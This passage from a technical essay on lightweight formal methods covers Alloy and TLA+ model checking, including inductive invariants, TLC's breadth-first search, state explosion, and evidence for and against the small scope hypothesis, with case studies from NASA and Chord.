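  caches' = (caches - new->Host) ++ old->new
}
```

The property holds when this operation replaces `update`. Any new loop would have to go from `old` to `new` and then continue, but `new` no longer has an entry.

The repair works only if the update arrives immediately. Suppose the mobile host leaves h1 for h0, and the update to h1 is slow. By the time it arrives, the mobile host has come back and h1 has deleted its entry. The late update makes h1 point to h0 again, and when h0 receives its own update, the loop is complete. To prevent this, hosts must also ignore out-of-date updates. Jackson and colleagues included that rule only in their specification of messages, because they considered it irrelevant to the caches. They could find the flaw without this rule, but they would need it to confirm a repair.

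### Why one step covers whole runs

The search checks only two states at a time, but if it finds no counterexample, the result applies to runs of any length. For the repaired `move`, the search tried every move from every loop-free state with up to three hosts, and none produced a loop. The caches start empty, so a run within that bound begins in a loop-free state, and each move leads to another loop-free state.

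The proof about the repaired folder move used the same induction, but Alloy checks the inductive step by searching, so its result holds only for networks of up to three hosts.

Starting from any loop-free state also lets Alloy find errors that would take many steps to reach from an initial state. In the telephone design from Jackson's 2017 keynote, one step can start from any of the 2²⁵ arrangements of users and calls, but reaching the fullest one from an empty system might take 25 steps.

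The same advantage mattered for Mobile IPv6. Creating the loop from an empty network takes four operations, because the mobile host must move twice and both updates must arrive. In the 1997 model, this requires two messages and six timestamps, five for the clock and a later one for the entries' expiry. A search from the empty network with Nitpick's one message and three timestamps would have missed the flaw.

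The drawback is that the search may start from a state that no real run can reach. Practical Alloy's *Inductive invariants*, a chapter of an online textbook, has an example in which users upload and share files, move them to a trash folder and empty the trash. The designer wants every shared file to be an uploaded one. Alloy reports a counterexample that begins with a shared file in the trash. Emptying the trash removes the file but leaves it marked as shared. In the actual design, a shared file can't be in the trash, because moving a file there ends its sharing.

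The remedy is to check a stronger invariant: every shared file is uploaded and not in the trash. This invariant excludes the impossible starting state, every operation preserves it, and the original property follows from it. With a scope of ten, the one-step check took less than a second, while a search through all runs from the initial state took a couple of minutes. But finding a suitable invariant is often very hard, and Practical Alloy recommends searching whole runs at least as a first step.

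Jackson and colleagues saw value in the extra work. If a property holds only because certain states are unreachable, the design is fragile, and a later change to one operation can make another go wrong. Suppose the developers of the file-sharing system let users share files directly from the trash. Emptying the trash would then break the original property, although nobody had changed that operation. Checking the stronger invariant would show that the new sharing operation was the cause.

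### Searching whole runs in Alloy 6

Earlier versions of Alloy had no built-in notion of time. To search whole runs, users typically added states to the model as another kind of object and recorded which pairs each relation contained in each state. They also had to decide how many states to allow. In the 2002 talk, Jackson suggested having the tool search for a run of k + 1 steps that never visits the same state twice. If there is none, every reachable state is at most k steps from the start. This limit can be much higher than necessary, because a run that never repeats a state may still take many more steps than the shortest route to the states it visits.

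Alloy 6 added operators such as `always`, which requires a condition to hold in the current state and every later one, and `eventually`, which requires it to hold in at least one of them. A user can describe the initial state and the permitted steps, then check `always acyclic`. Runs in Alloy 6 are infinite, but the tool represents each one as a finite sequence whose last state leads back to an earlier state. This representation also lets users check that something eventually happens, such as the delivery of a message. The one-step method can't check this.

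By default, Alloy considers sequences of up to ten steps. The setting `1.. steps` removes that limit but requires a separate model checker, either NuSMV or nuXmv. Once the user has fixed the number of hosts, the number of states is finite, so in theory the search always ends. In practice it may take too long or run out of memory, and Alloy's documentation advises saving it for small models in which the bounded search no longer finds counterexamples. Even a completed search covers only networks with no more hosts than the scope allows.

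## How TLA+ model checking explores a design's states

Jackson restricted Alloy's language so that a tool could analyse what users wrote in it. Leslie Lamport, by contrast, designed TLA+ for describing systems in which several processes run at once, and for proving theorems about them. A colleague, Yuan Yu, later wrote a model checker for it called TLC, which works through a design's states one by one instead of turning the search into a formula for a solver.

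### A shared counter as a state machine

In TLA+, a state gives a value to every variable, and an execution is a sequence of states. As Lamport explains in *A High-Level View of TLA+*, an initial condition specifies the starting states, and a next-state relation specifies the permitted steps, where a step is a pair of successive states. Engineers usually build the next-state relation out of actions, one for each kind of step.

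Suppose two processes share a counter that starts at 0. Each process reads the counter into a private copy, then writes the copy plus one back to the counter. The designer expects the counter to be 2 when both have finished. Here is the design in TLA+:

```
EXTENDS Naturals
CONSTANT Proc
VARIABLES counter, stage, copy

Init ==
  /\ counter = 0
  /\ stage = [p \in Proc |-> "read"]
  /\ copy  = [p \in Proc |-> 0]

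Read(p) ==
  /\ stage[p] = "read"
  /\ copy'  = [copy EXCEPT ![p] = counter]
  /\ stage' = [stage EXCEPT ![p] = "write"]
  /\ counter' = counter

Write(p) ==
  /\ stage[p] = "write"
  /\ counter' = copy[p] + 1
  /\ stage' = [stage EXCEPT ![p] = "done"]
  /\ copy' = copy

Next == \E p \in Proc : Read(p) \/ Write(p)

Correct == (\A p \in Proc : stage[p] = "done") => counter = 2
```

The symbols `/\` and `\/` mean "and" and "or", `\E` means "there is", `\A` means "for all" and `=>` means "implies". As in Alloy 6, a prime marks a value in the next state. An action is a formula about two states, not an instruction. `Read(p)` is true of a step if p was waiting to read before the step and, afterwards, p's copy equals the counter, p is ready to write, and nothing else has changed. `Correct` is the invariant to check.

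The next-state relation defines which steps are allowed but doesn't require any of them to happen. TLA+ specifications also normally allow steps that leave every variable unchanged, because parts of the system outside the specification may be changing in the meantime. So nothing above requires either process to finish. To check that both eventually finish, the designer has to add a fairness condition, for example that the processes can't stop forever while a step is still possible.

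Liveness properties are requirements that something must eventually happen. In *Specifying Systems*, Lamport (2002) thought them likely to be the least important part of a specification. In *High-Level Specifications*, Batson and Lamport (2003) reported that engineers usually don't write them and that tools can check them only for extremely small models of real systems.

### How TLC finds the lost update

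*Model Checking TLA+ Specifications* (Yu, Manolios and Lamport, 1999) describes how TLC works. TLC keeps a set of the states it has found and a queue of those whose next states it has yet to examine. Both begin with the initial states. TLC takes the first state from the queue, works out every possible next state and looks each one up in the set. If a state is new, TLC checks the invariants, then adds the state to the set and to the end of the queue. The search is therefore breadth-first, which means TLC finds every state one step from the start before any that is two steps away.

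The counter design has 13 reachable states. If TLC always tries process 1 first, it finds them in this order:

| State | Steps from start | Counter | Process 1: stage, copy | Process 2: stage, copy | Next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | read, 0 | read, 0 | 2, 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | write, 0 | read, 0 | 4, 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | read, 0 | write, 0 | 5, 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | done, 0 | read, 0 | 7 |
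| 5 | 2 | 0 | write, 0 | write, 0 | 8, 9 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | read, 0 | done, 0 | 10 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | done, 0 | write, 1 | 11 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | done, 0 | write, 0 | 12 |
| 9 | 3 | 1 | write, 0 | done, 0 | 12 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | write, 1 | done, 0 | 13 |
| 11 | 4 | 2 | done, 0 | done, 1 | none |
| 12 | 4 | 1 | done, 0 | done, 0 | none |
| 13 | 4 | 2 | done, 1 | done, 0 | none |

The invariant fails in state 12, where both processes are done but the counter is 1. TLC reports the error as soon as it generates this state, before it gets to state 13. The failing run has four steps:

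1. Process 1 reads 0.
2. Process 2 reads 0.
3. Process 1 writes 1.
4. Process 2 also writes 1, so one update is lost.

Four of the six possible orders of the steps end this way. Tests could still miss the error for a long time, since on a real computer one process often finishes both its steps before the other begins.

TLC can print the run because it stores each state with a pointer to the state it came from. Here the pointers lead from 12 back through 8, 5 and 2 to 1. When TLC runs on a single thread, breadth-first search guarantees that no shorter run violates the invariant. The run starts from an initial state, whereas Alloy's one-step checks can report a counterexample that begins in an unreachable state.

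To save memory, the set holds only a fingerprint of each state, a 64-bit number computed from its contents. If two different states had the same fingerprint, TLC would skip the second and might miss an error. Felipe (2025), answering a question on the TLA+ mailing list, called this possibility too remote to matter, which is usually right. If fingerprints behave like random numbers, the chance that any two states share one is about 4 in a million for 12 million states, but about 2% for 900 million, the largest search that Batson and Lamport knew of in 2003. That search took about two weeks on a four-processor machine.

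### State explosion

Adding processes to the counter design, and changing the 2 in the invariant to match, makes the search grow quickly:

| Processes | Possible orders of the steps | Reachable states | States if processes are interchangeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 13 | 8 |
| 3 | 90 | 84 | 22 |
| 4 | 2,520 | 755 | 63 |

Specialists call this growth "state explosion." TLC reduces the work by recording the states it has visited. With four processes, it examines 755 states instead of 2,520 separate runs, but each new process still multiplies the work.

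Konnov, Kuppe and Merz (2022), in *Specification and Verification with the TLA+ Trifecta*, counted the states of a group of computers, or nodes, that send each other work and must detect when all of it is finished. In their simplest model, each node is active or inactive and has at most three messages waiting, so it has eight possible conditions. Four nodes have 8⁴, or 4,096, combinations. TLC found 4,097 states because the finished system has two, one before and one after it detects that the work is over. With six nodes, there were 262,145 states.

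They then modelled an actual detection algorithm, in which the nodes pass a token around a ring. Three nodes gave 1.3 million states and took 42 seconds to check. Four gave 219 million and took about 50 minutes, and they considered checking six hopeless. Stopping at three would have been risky, since an error they planted in the token-passing rule causes no failure until there are four nodes. The amount of computation the search needs still influences how much detail people include, even in *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026), where AI systems write the specifications.

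One remedy is symmetry reduction, TLC's counterpart to Alloy's symmetry breaking. States 2 and 3 of the counter design differ only in which process has read the counter, so TLC can treat them as one. The last column of the table shows the reduced state counts, which still nearly triple with each added process. Alloy finds many symmetries by itself, but TLC's users have to declare them. If they declare two processes interchangeable when the design gives one of them priority, TLC may skip a state it needs to check.

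TLC can also generate random runs, which can go much deeper than a full search, but there is no way to know how much they have missed. Konnov and colleagues tried this on six errors they had seen while teaching, with seven nodes and runs of up to 100 states. For each error, most attempts found a violation within two or three seconds.

Kuppe (2023), in *TLA+*, described a Microsoft system that keeps data consistent across several servers. Breadth-first search took two days on a powerful machine to find an error in the design, while random exploration found the same error in about ten minutes. Engineers had tuned the random search by making simulated failures rarer and starting from randomly chosen reachable states. Its counterexample was harder to read, with 89 states compared with 29 from breadth-first search.

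### Partiality without a restricted language

TLA+ has none of the language restrictions that Jackson and Wing recommended. It contains ordinary logic and set theory, and a user can specify a program that decides whether any program will halt, although no such program can exist.

TLC can evaluate only some of what TLA+ can express. For example, it can evaluate the set of numbers from 0 to 5 that are less than 4, but not the set of all natural numbers less than 4. The two sets are the same, but TLC lists the candidates first, and in the second case the list never ends. Engineers can usually get around such limits by changing a few lines. Yu and colleagues accepted these limits so that they could check the designers' own specification rather than a translation, and use the same text for proofs. This choice also made TLC slower. Batson and Lamport guessed that it was about ten times slower than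 similar tools with simpler languages.

A TLA+ specification models only part of a system, and TLC searches only part of the specification's state space. Much like Jackson and Wing, Lamport recommends in *Specifying Systems* specifying the parts of a system where doing so is most likely to reveal errors. With TLA+ these are usually the interactions between processes.

Engineers also have to choose what Lamport calls the grain of atomicity, meaning how much happens in one step. If the counter's designer had combined reading and writing into a single step and left out the private copies, the model would have only four states and the invariant would hold. This model would suit a processor that can add one to the counter in a single uninterruptible operation. It would be wrong for the original design, but the mistake would not show up in TLC's output, so engineers would have to compare the model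 with the program to find it.

The limits on the search are much like Alloy's scope. Many designs have infinitely many states, for example because a message queue can grow without limit. A separate configuration file fixes the number of processes and can name a constraint that caps the queue, so the specification stays general. Lamport wrote the comment "Is this big enough?" beside a set of two data values in one of the book's sample files. Engineers raise the limits until they are confident or the search takes too long.

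In 1996, Jackson and Wing expected a large system to need several overlapping specifications. Batson and Lamport instead wanted a single one, typically about 2,000 lines long, for the whole high-level design, arguing that engineers can't understand a system by studying its components in isolation. A single specification avoids having to check that separate ones agree, but produces a larger model for TLC to search.

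### Lamport's reasons for specifying

Lamport's main reason for writing specifications, which is close to Hall's, is that it helps people think clearly before they start coding. He applies this mostly to informal specifications in *Who Builds a House Without Drawing Blueprints?* (*Communications of the ACM*, 2015), where he estimates that a couple of sentences of prose are enough for 95% of the code programmers write. For him, as for Jackson and Wing, the main reason to make a specification formal is so that tools can check it.

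Lamport observed that engineers usually start writing formal specifications to find errors and only later notice that writing them improves their thinking. His own example was a standard algorithm for finding the connected parts of a graph. He needed to make changes that seemed simple, but getting them right with TLA+ took a full day.

Lamport had not expected TLA+ to have a useful model checker. Batson and Lamport recalled that making tools possible was not one of the language's design criteria, and that Lamport had advised Yu against trying to build a model checker. The idea for the checker, TLC, came from a proof about the protocol that keeps memory caches consistent in a multiprocessor computer. Lamport, Yu and two colleagues had spent about two person-years on this work, writing 1,900 lines of specification and about 6,000 lines of proof, and realised that a model checker could test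 a proposed invariant before anyone tried to prove it.

In a later note on *Model Checking TLA+ Specifications*, Lamport wrote that Yu had succeeded "beyond my most optimistic hopes". Companies including Intel, Amazon and Microsoft later used TLA+. In a 2015 essay, Lamport wrote that exhaustive checking was surprisingly effective even with small models, but he gave no figures.

### Apalache and the TLA+ proof system

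The work on the cache protocol also uncovered an error that occurs only with at least four processors, two memory locations and more than 15 messages. In *Specifying and Verifying Systems With TLA+* (2002), Lamport, Matthews and colleagues said they believed that only a proof could have found it, because a model that large would have too many states to check exhaustively. Faster computers may have weakened that claim since.

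*TLA+ Model Checking Made Symbolic* (Konnov, Kukovec and Tran, 2019) presented the approach behind Apalache, a model checker that works more like Alloy. Apalache translates all runs up to a chosen length into constraints for an SMT solver, which is like a SAT solver but can also reason about integers. It therefore needs no cap on the number of waiting messages, but the user still has to fix the number of processes, and checking slows down considerably as runs get longer.

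Apalache is most useful for one-step checks, which cover runs of any length, just as they do in Alloy. If the designer repairs the counter by making each process add one in a single step, a suitable invariant is that the counter equals the number of processes that are done. Both numbers start at 0, every step adds one to each, and when all the processes are done, the invariant implies the result the designer wants. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) lists the commands for checking these three points with Apalache.

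Apalache completed the one-step check on the simple model of nodes exchanging work in 20 seconds with 100 nodes. Even with at most three messages waiting at each node, that model has about 10⁹⁰ states, far too many to list. As with Alloy, the difficulty is finding the invariant. For the token algorithm, Konnov and colleagues used a much more complicated invariant from a note by Edsger Dijkstra, and checking it took 11 seconds with only four nodes.

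The TLA+ proof system, TLAPS, removes the limit on the number of processes. The user writes a proof as a hierarchy of steps, and TLAPS passes the steps to automatic provers. For the repaired counter, the argument above already works for any number of processes, so the user only has to write it out.

Konnov and colleagues proved the token algorithm correct, including that it eventually detects the end of the work. The proof took about 585 lines and less than two and a half person-days, though they assumed some elementary facts about sums without proving them. *Formal Verification of a Distributed Dynamic Reconfiguration Protocol* (2021) used TLAPS on a protocol for changing which servers belong to a group that keeps copies of the same data.

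Konnov and colleagues recommend starting with TLC on small cases, then using Apalache to check invariants, and writing a proof only when the model checkers find no more errors and engineers need more confidence in the design. Because TLC, Apalache and the proof system all accept TLA+, engineers can test an invariant before trying to prove it, as Yu and colleagues had intended.

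## Whether small cases reveal most errors: theory and controlled experiments

Alloy and TLC both search small versions of a design, so the value of a successful check depends on how often large versions fail when small ones don't. The small scope hypothesis is the conjecture that most design errors show up in some small example. *On the Small-Scope Hypothesis for Testing Answer-Set Programs* (Oetsch, Prischink and colleagues, 2012) traces it to a 1996 paper by Jackson and Craig Damon.

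Let m be the size of a faulty design's smallest counterexample. A complete search at scope s finds an error exactly when m is at most s. The small scope hypothesis is that m is small for most of the faulty designs engineers produce. No theorem can establish this, because it is a claim about the mistakes people make, and "most" and "small" have no fixed values.

Even if the hypothesis is true, a design that passes may well be wrong. Suppose 80 of 100 new designs contain an error and the search exposes 95% of those errors. It catches 76 faulty designs and misses 4, so 4 of the 24 designs that pass, or one in six, are wrong.

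### Why a bounded search is not a proof

For any scope, some design fails only above it. Suppose a system numbers its messages from 0 to 65,535 and then starts again at 0, and the designer assumes that no two waiting messages have the same number. This holds in every run with up to 65,536 messages and can fail in a run with one more. A search limited to three messages, or even three thousand, finds no error. An engineer can expose the error with three messages by shrinking the model's range to two numbers, but only after realising that the limit matters.

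Oetsch and colleagues proved that no tool can calculate a sufficient scope for every design. Even for Horn programs, a simple class of programs made of if-then rules without negation, no algorithm can decide, for every program and every number n, whether passing all tests of scope n implies that the program is correct.

Suppose such an algorithm existed. The implication is false only if the program passes all the tests but is incorrect, so a "no" would mean that the program is incorrect. After a "yes", running the finite set of tests would show whether the program is correct, so correctness would be decidable in every case. But when a second Horn program defines the correct output, deciding correctness means deciding whether two programs always agree, which was already known to be undecidable.

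### When a small scope is enough

Some restricted logics have a small-model property, which means that if a set of statements has an example, it has one below a size computable from the statements. Suppose a model describes folders by a relation *above* with two rules: no folder is above itself, and if f is above g and g is above h, then f is above h. The claim to check is that no two folders are each above the other.

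A counterexample of any size must contain two folders, a and b, that break the claim. Deleting all the other folders still leaves a counterexample, because a and b still break the claim and both rules still hold. Removing folders can't make a rule about all folders false. So if a search with two folders finds no counterexample, none exists at any size. The same argument works whenever the rules only state what is true of all objects and a violation consists of a fixed number of objects. It fails if a rule requires something to exist, such as a parent for every folder except the root, because the deletion might remove the parent.

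A cutoff theorem applies similar reasoning to protocols. It gives a number of processes, the cutoff, such that a property that holds for that many also holds for any larger number. Suppose several processes share a printer, and a process may start printing only if no other process is printing. Checking and starting happen in one step. If a run with 50 processes could end with two of them printing, removing the other 48 would leave a faulty run with two processes. Each remaining step would still be allowed, because if no other process was printing before the removal, none would be printing after it. Two is therefore a cutoff for the property that no two processes print at once.

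The argument fails if a process may act only after some other process has acted, because the deletion might remove that other process. Researchers have proved cutoffs for some protocols of this type, including certain token rings, but each family needs its own proof and the cutoff may be larger. For the token algorithm that Konnov and colleagues checked, any cutoff would have to be at least four, since the error they planted causes no failure with three nodes.

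Sotoudeh (2025), in *Automated Verification of Monotonic Data Structure Traversals in C*, automated a related argument for code that moves steadily through a list, string or tree. One example program sets every element of an array to zero, then reports a failure if a second pass finds a nonzero element. Sotoudeh's tool, Shrinker, checks arrays with at most one element directly. For a longer array, it compares the program's run with a run on the same array without its first element, and shows that if the longer array caused a failure, the shorter one would too. Repeating this step would reduce any failure to one on an array with at most one element, which the direct check rules out, so no array causes a failure.

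On a benchmark drawn from Linux, Git and other large C projects, Shrinker solved 58 string problems and 20 list problems, while the next-best tool solved 20 and 9, respectively. The method helps little with programs that behave differently when their input shrinks.

### Seeded faults in data structures

Most designs have no such theorem, so the hypothesis has to be tested by experiment. Alexandr Andoni, Dumitru Daniliuc, Sarfraz Khurshid and Darko Marinov did this with Java code in a 2002 draft, *Evaluating the "Small Scope Hypothesis"*. *An Evaluation of Exhaustive Testing for Data Structures*, by Marinov, Andoni and colleagues, gives a fuller account.

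The experiment covered ten data structures, including lists, heaps and search trees. A program made between 205 and 297 altered copies of each, 2,595 in all. These copies, called mutants, contained small changes such as `<=` in place of `<`, or one variable in place of another. A second tool, Korat, generated every valid input up to a given scope, leaving out duplicates that differed only in the identity of their nodes. For a search tree, scope three means at most three nodes and three possible values. A mutant counted as detected if, on any input, it gave a different output from the original, damaged the data structure, ran too long or ran out of memory.

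This table shows the percentage of mutants detected at each scope for five of the structures:

| Structure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked list | 58.2 | 98.8 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Search tree | 26.1 | 69.9 | 79.8 | 92.6 | 98.5 | 99.3 | 99.3 |
| Sorted list | 33.3 | 52.8 | 90.0 | 93.9 | 96.5 | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Heap in an array | 39.1 | 43.8 | 69.7 | 86.1 | 89.8 | 96.4 | 96.7 |
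| Fibonacci heap | 15.8 | 44.1 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 88.9 | not reported | not reported |

At the largest scopes reported, the tests detected more than 90% of the mutants for eight of the ten structures. The true rates are higher, because some mutants behave exactly like the original and no test can detect them. Marinov and colleagues found that all the surviving mutants they inspected for the Fibonacci heap were equivalent to the original in this way. They were less sure about a balanced tree from Java's standard library, so they raised the scope to eight, and the tests still missed its surviving mutants. This is weaker evidence than inspection because it partly assumes the hypothesis being tested.

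One mutant shows how an error can appear only once the input reaches a certain size. When removing an element from a search tree, the code sometimes uses a loop to walk down a branch, and the mutant returns to the same node each time instead of moving to the next. In trees of up to four nodes, the loop runs at most once, so the mutant behaves correctly even though these trees exercise every line of the removal code. With five nodes, it can loop forever.

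These results favour taking "small" to mean six or seven rather than two or three. Alloy's default scope is three, and at that scope the tests found 99.6% of the linked list's mutants but only 61% of the balanced tree's. Larger scopes take much longer to check, however. *Verified LLM-Driven Synthesis for Concept Design* (2026) timed Alloy 6 on several application designs. At the default settings of scope three and ten steps, every check took less than a minute. Each increase of one in the scope multiplied the time by a large factor, at least ten for some versions of a course-management system, while allowing more steps increased it much less.

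Marinov and colleagues also compared complete searches with random samples. For each structure, they tested every input in one scope and an equal number of random inputs from the next larger scope. The random inputs detected fewer mutants for five structures, the same number for three and more for two. Testing every small case was therefore usually at least as good as sampling somewhat larger ones.

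### Later experiments

Oetsch and colleagues repeated the experiment on answer-set programs, in which the user writes rules describing a solution and a solver finds the solutions. They made up to 300 mutants for each of twenty problems from a programming competition and measured scope by the number of different constants in an input. They concluded that small scopes were enough, but detection often rose in jumps:

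| Problem | Percentage of mutants detected, by scope |
|---|---|
| Knight's tour | 0 at 5, 77 at 6, 78 at 7 |
| Labyrinth | 6 at 6, 7 at 7, 94 at 8 |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 60 at 4 and 5, 84 at 6 and 7, 94 at 8 |

In Sokoban, an engineer who raised the scope until a larger one found nothing new would have stopped at scope five, with a third of the detectable mutants still undetected. Oetsch and colleagues suggested a better starting scope, the number of constants already in the program plus the largest number of variables in any rule. Every program they tested needed a few more constants than this. The advice depends on the structure of the program, so it doesn't apply directly to Alloy or TLA+.

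In both experiments, correctness meant matching the original program, which an engineer with a new design doesn't have. Chin and Pearce (2021), in *Finding Bugs with Specification-Based Testing is Easy!*, came closer to ordinary practice. They tested more than 1,800 mutants of programs in Whiley, a language in which programmers write specifications alongside the code, using a tool that checks each output against the specification. They found this effective in many cases. Testing only a sample of the possible inputs saved time but found modestly fewer bugs. By default, the tool limits arrays to three elements and integers to the range −3 to 3, which allows 400 different integer arrays. Raising the maximum length to eight allows about 6.7 million.

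### What seeded faults leave open

The experiments show that a small input usually reveals a small mistake in code of this kind. Extending that result to complicated mistakes requires the coupling effect, the assumption that tests which catch simple faults also catch most complex ones. Oetsch and colleagues credit it to a 1978 paper by DeMillo, Lipton and Frederick Sayward. DeMillo and Lipton, who attacked program proof in 1979, therefore also supplied a premise for this defence of bounded search.

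I would treat the experiments as good evidence about recursive data structures but only suggestive evidence about protocols. Design errors are often omissions. The Mobile IPv6 draft lacked a message that would make a router delete an old location, and changing a single operator in a correct protocol would rarely produce such an omission. The textbook structures are also unusually regular, since an operation on a tree of seventy nodes mostly repeats what it does on a tree of seven. Systems with capacity limits, timeouts or numbers that wrap around can behave differently once they pass a threshold, as in the message-numbering example. None of the ten structures involved several processes running at once, and engineers mostly use TLA+ for systems that do.

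### Why bugs already found are weak evidence

Supporters of the hypothesis can also cite the many real errors that tools have found with a few objects, but a search limited to scope three can report only errors that appear at scope three. The search that found the two-host flaw in Mobile IPv6, for example, was limited to three hosts. Suppose one set of designs contains 100 errors that need at most three objects, and another contains the same 100 plus 100 more that need ten. A scope-three search would report the same 100 errors for both sets.

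The computation needed to check larger scopes strengthens this effect. *An Evolutionary Approach for Analyzing Alloy Specifications* (Wang, Bagheri and Cohen, 2018) observes that users need to repeat their checks at larger scopes to gain confidence, but that the computation required grows exponentially with the scope. Breadth-first search creates a similar bias toward short runs, because it reaches short failures first and may run out of time before it reaches long ones. The counterexample lengths in *Specula* may also reflect this bias.

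*The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) examines a related conjecture, that most bugs affect many positions in a program's output. Its results show how convincing such a record can look. The study covered 6,988 AI-written programs for graphics processors, which produce large arrays of numbers and had all passed ordinary tests. Its tool, Dirigo, picks one position in the output and checks whether it is correct for every possible input. Dirigo found bugs in 600 programs, 226 of them with this check. Of those 226 bugs, 218 appeared at the first position it tried.

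That is 96%, but only of the bugs that Dirigo found. It ran out of time on 1,175 programs and checked only some of the positions in many others, so it could have missed rare bugs. One bug it found affected about one position in a thousand and took 1,289 positions to find. But Dirigo checked every position in 1,646 programs and found no error, so at least those programs had no rare bugs that it missed.

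Better evidence comes from errors found by means other than a small search, such as proofs, tests or failures in running systems. One can then ask how small a case would have revealed each error. The cache-protocol error that needed four processors and more than 15 messages is a counterexample of this kind, though a single case can't show how common such errors are. Wang and colleagues built another possible source, a version of Alloy that uses a genetic algorithm to look for examples at scopes where the standard search fails. Any example it finds is real, but there may still be examples when it finds none.

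### What Alloy users get wrong

The hypothesis is about errors that violate the stated property. If the property or the model is wrong, a larger scope may not help. *An Empirical Study Assessing Software Modeling in Alloy* (Mansoor, Bagheri and colleagues, 2023) examined how well people notice such mistakes. Its 30 participants, 17 novices and 13 people with more experience, received written requirements and three Alloy models containing ten planted bugs. Three of the bugs were syntax errors, which the tool reports, and the other seven changed the meaning of the model. Participants earned one point for a correct repair and half a point for finding the faulty line without repairing it.

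| | Novices | More experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax errors, out of 3 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Errors of meaning, out of 7 | 3.2 | 5.7 |
| Total, out of 10 | 5.6 | 8.6 |

One planted bug was in the ordering rule for a balanced search tree. The correct rule requires every value in the left branch below a node to be smaller than the node's own value, but the faulty rule compared the node only with its left child. The faulty rule accepts a tree with 2 at the root, 1 and 4 as its children, and 3 as the right child of 1, even though 3 is in the left branch below 2. No smaller balanced tree exposes the bug, so a search limited to three nodes would miss it.

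Writing a model was much harder than repairing one. Sixteen participants had to complete a partial model of a linked list, including the operations that insert and remove an element. Only two got insertion right and three got removal right, all from the more experienced group. Nobody completed every part correctly. Nine wrote a correct assertion that the list has no loops, but seven of them had a wrong or missing insertion operation. The assertion doesn't check whether insertion keeps the old elements and adds only the new one.

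Wrong specifications went unnoticed. According to the logs, only two participants ran their insertion operation to see what it did. Alloy displayed an incorrect example, in which the lists before and after differed by more than the new element, but seeing it didn't lead to a correct operation. Jackson valued simulation because examples can reveal requirements that nobody wrote down, but this works only if users ask for examples and recognise a bad one. Mansoor and colleagues recommended highlighting the affected objects in Alloy's diagrams.

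The study was small, and participants worked remotely on textbook problems for a $10 gift card, so professionals modelling their own systems might do better. The results may also overstate how well beginners do, since Mansoor and colleagues left out a few people who gave up because they did not understand Alloy.

Some mistakes make every check succeed. Suppose a designer writes that every folder sits inside another folder, forgetting the exception for the root, and also that no folder contains itself, even indirectly. With finitely many folders, going up from any folder eventually reaches one already visited, so the two rules exclude every state that contains a folder. Alloy then finds no counterexample to any claim about all folders, whatever the scope. Asking it for an example with at least one folder would expose the mistake.

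Similar problems occur in working projects. *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (2026) examined bounded model checking of program code, which covers executions only up to a fixed limit. The checks were quick, with a median time of 0.62 seconds. But of the checks that the study classified by what limited them, 63 (51%) used fixed inputs or configurations. The small scope hypothesis doesn't support such checks, because they don't cover all the small cases. In another eight (6%), execution ended before it reached the assertions, so the checks passed without testing them.

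## What case studies and company reports found

The controlled experiments tested small changes to finished programs. Case studies and company reports cover mistakes that working designers made, often in systems where several processes run at once. But the people describing a success usually took part in it, and almost none of them had a comparison group.

### NASA's partial models of spacecraft requirements

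In the 1990s, a team from several NASA centres applied formal methods to requirements for fault-protection software, which detects failures on a spacecraft and responds to them. *Using Formal Methods for Requirements Analysis of Critical Spacecraft Software* (Lutz and Ampo, 1994) reported on one spacecraft. *Experiences Using Formal Methods for Requirements Modeling* (Easterbrook, Lutz and colleagues) later described three studies, two on the International Space Station and one on Cassini, a probe to Saturn. In each study, one or two researchers worked part-time alongside the people writing the requirements and modelled only the parts that caused the most concern.

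| | Space station, general rules | Space station, communications bus | Cassini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements analysed | 18 pages | 15 pages | 85 pages |
| Main tools | PVS, a proof assistant | SCR, a notation based on tables, and Spin, a model checker | PVS |
| Effort | 2 person-months | 1.5 person-months | 12 person-months |
| Problems reported | 15, including 3 major | 4 major, plus minor ones | 37 |

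The researchers found many of the problems while writing the models, before any analysis. In the bus study, four people each turned the same long requirement, full of "and" and "or", into a table, and all four tables had different meanings. On Cassini, 11 of the 37 issues were undocumented assumptions, 10 were unusual cases that the requirements handled inadequately, 9 were mismatches between documents and 6 were imprecise terms. Only one was a logical error, which could leave a request waiting indefinitely behind more urgent ones. The researchers noticed it while reading and then confirmed it with PVS.

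These results favour Hall's view that writing a specification is valuable in itself. In the bus study, however, Easterbrook and colleagues judged that the problems found by checking properties were more serious than those found while writing the model, and thought people would probably have missed them at that stage without formal methods. One of these problems, found with Spin, was a timing mistake. Several rules included the condition that the software had tried a recovery action in the previous processing frame, a short cycle of computation. But the software paused after each action to let it take effect, and intervened again only after errors in two consecutive frames. By then the action was no longer in the previous frame, so the condition could never be true.

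The requirements changed about every two months, so the researchers kept the bus model small. It covered the steps from normal operation to each recovery action but not the return to normal. Easterbrook and Callahan (1997) pointed out in *Formal Methods for V&V of partial specifications* that contractors who check other people's specifications often have to analyse incomplete ones quickly. Even with a small model, the researchers reported one of the four major problems after the project had fixed it.

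Easterbrook and colleagues considered all three studies cost-effective, but no other team spent the same number of months inspecting the same pages by ordinary means for comparison. On Cassini, most of the work went into learning to use PVS, the kind of effort Jackson and Wing wanted to avoid. The people who wrote the space station's general rules also wanted to know whether fault protection would work as specified, which the study couldn't establish.

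### The published claims that failed in Chord

Chord is a protocol that lets many computers store and find data without a central server. A group at MIT introduced it in 2001 and listed "provable correctness" among its distinguishing features. Each member of the network has a numerical identifier and a pointer to its successor, the member with the next higher identifier. The last member points back to the first, so the pointers form a ring. Each member also keeps a short list of further successors in case the first fails.

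Members of a Chord ring may join, leave or fail at any time. The protocol is correct if, once these changes stop, it eventually restores a ring in which every member can reach every other. Some of the designers later published a paper listing properties they claimed were invariants.

Pamela Zave, in *Using Lightweight Modeling To Understand Chord* (2012), described the protocol in about 100 lines of Alloy and turned the claims into seven precise properties. The original version could violate all seven, under the designers' own assumptions about failures. Three of the violations make some searches for data fail until the protocol repairs the pointers. The other four properties are essential, because the protocol can't repair a violation:

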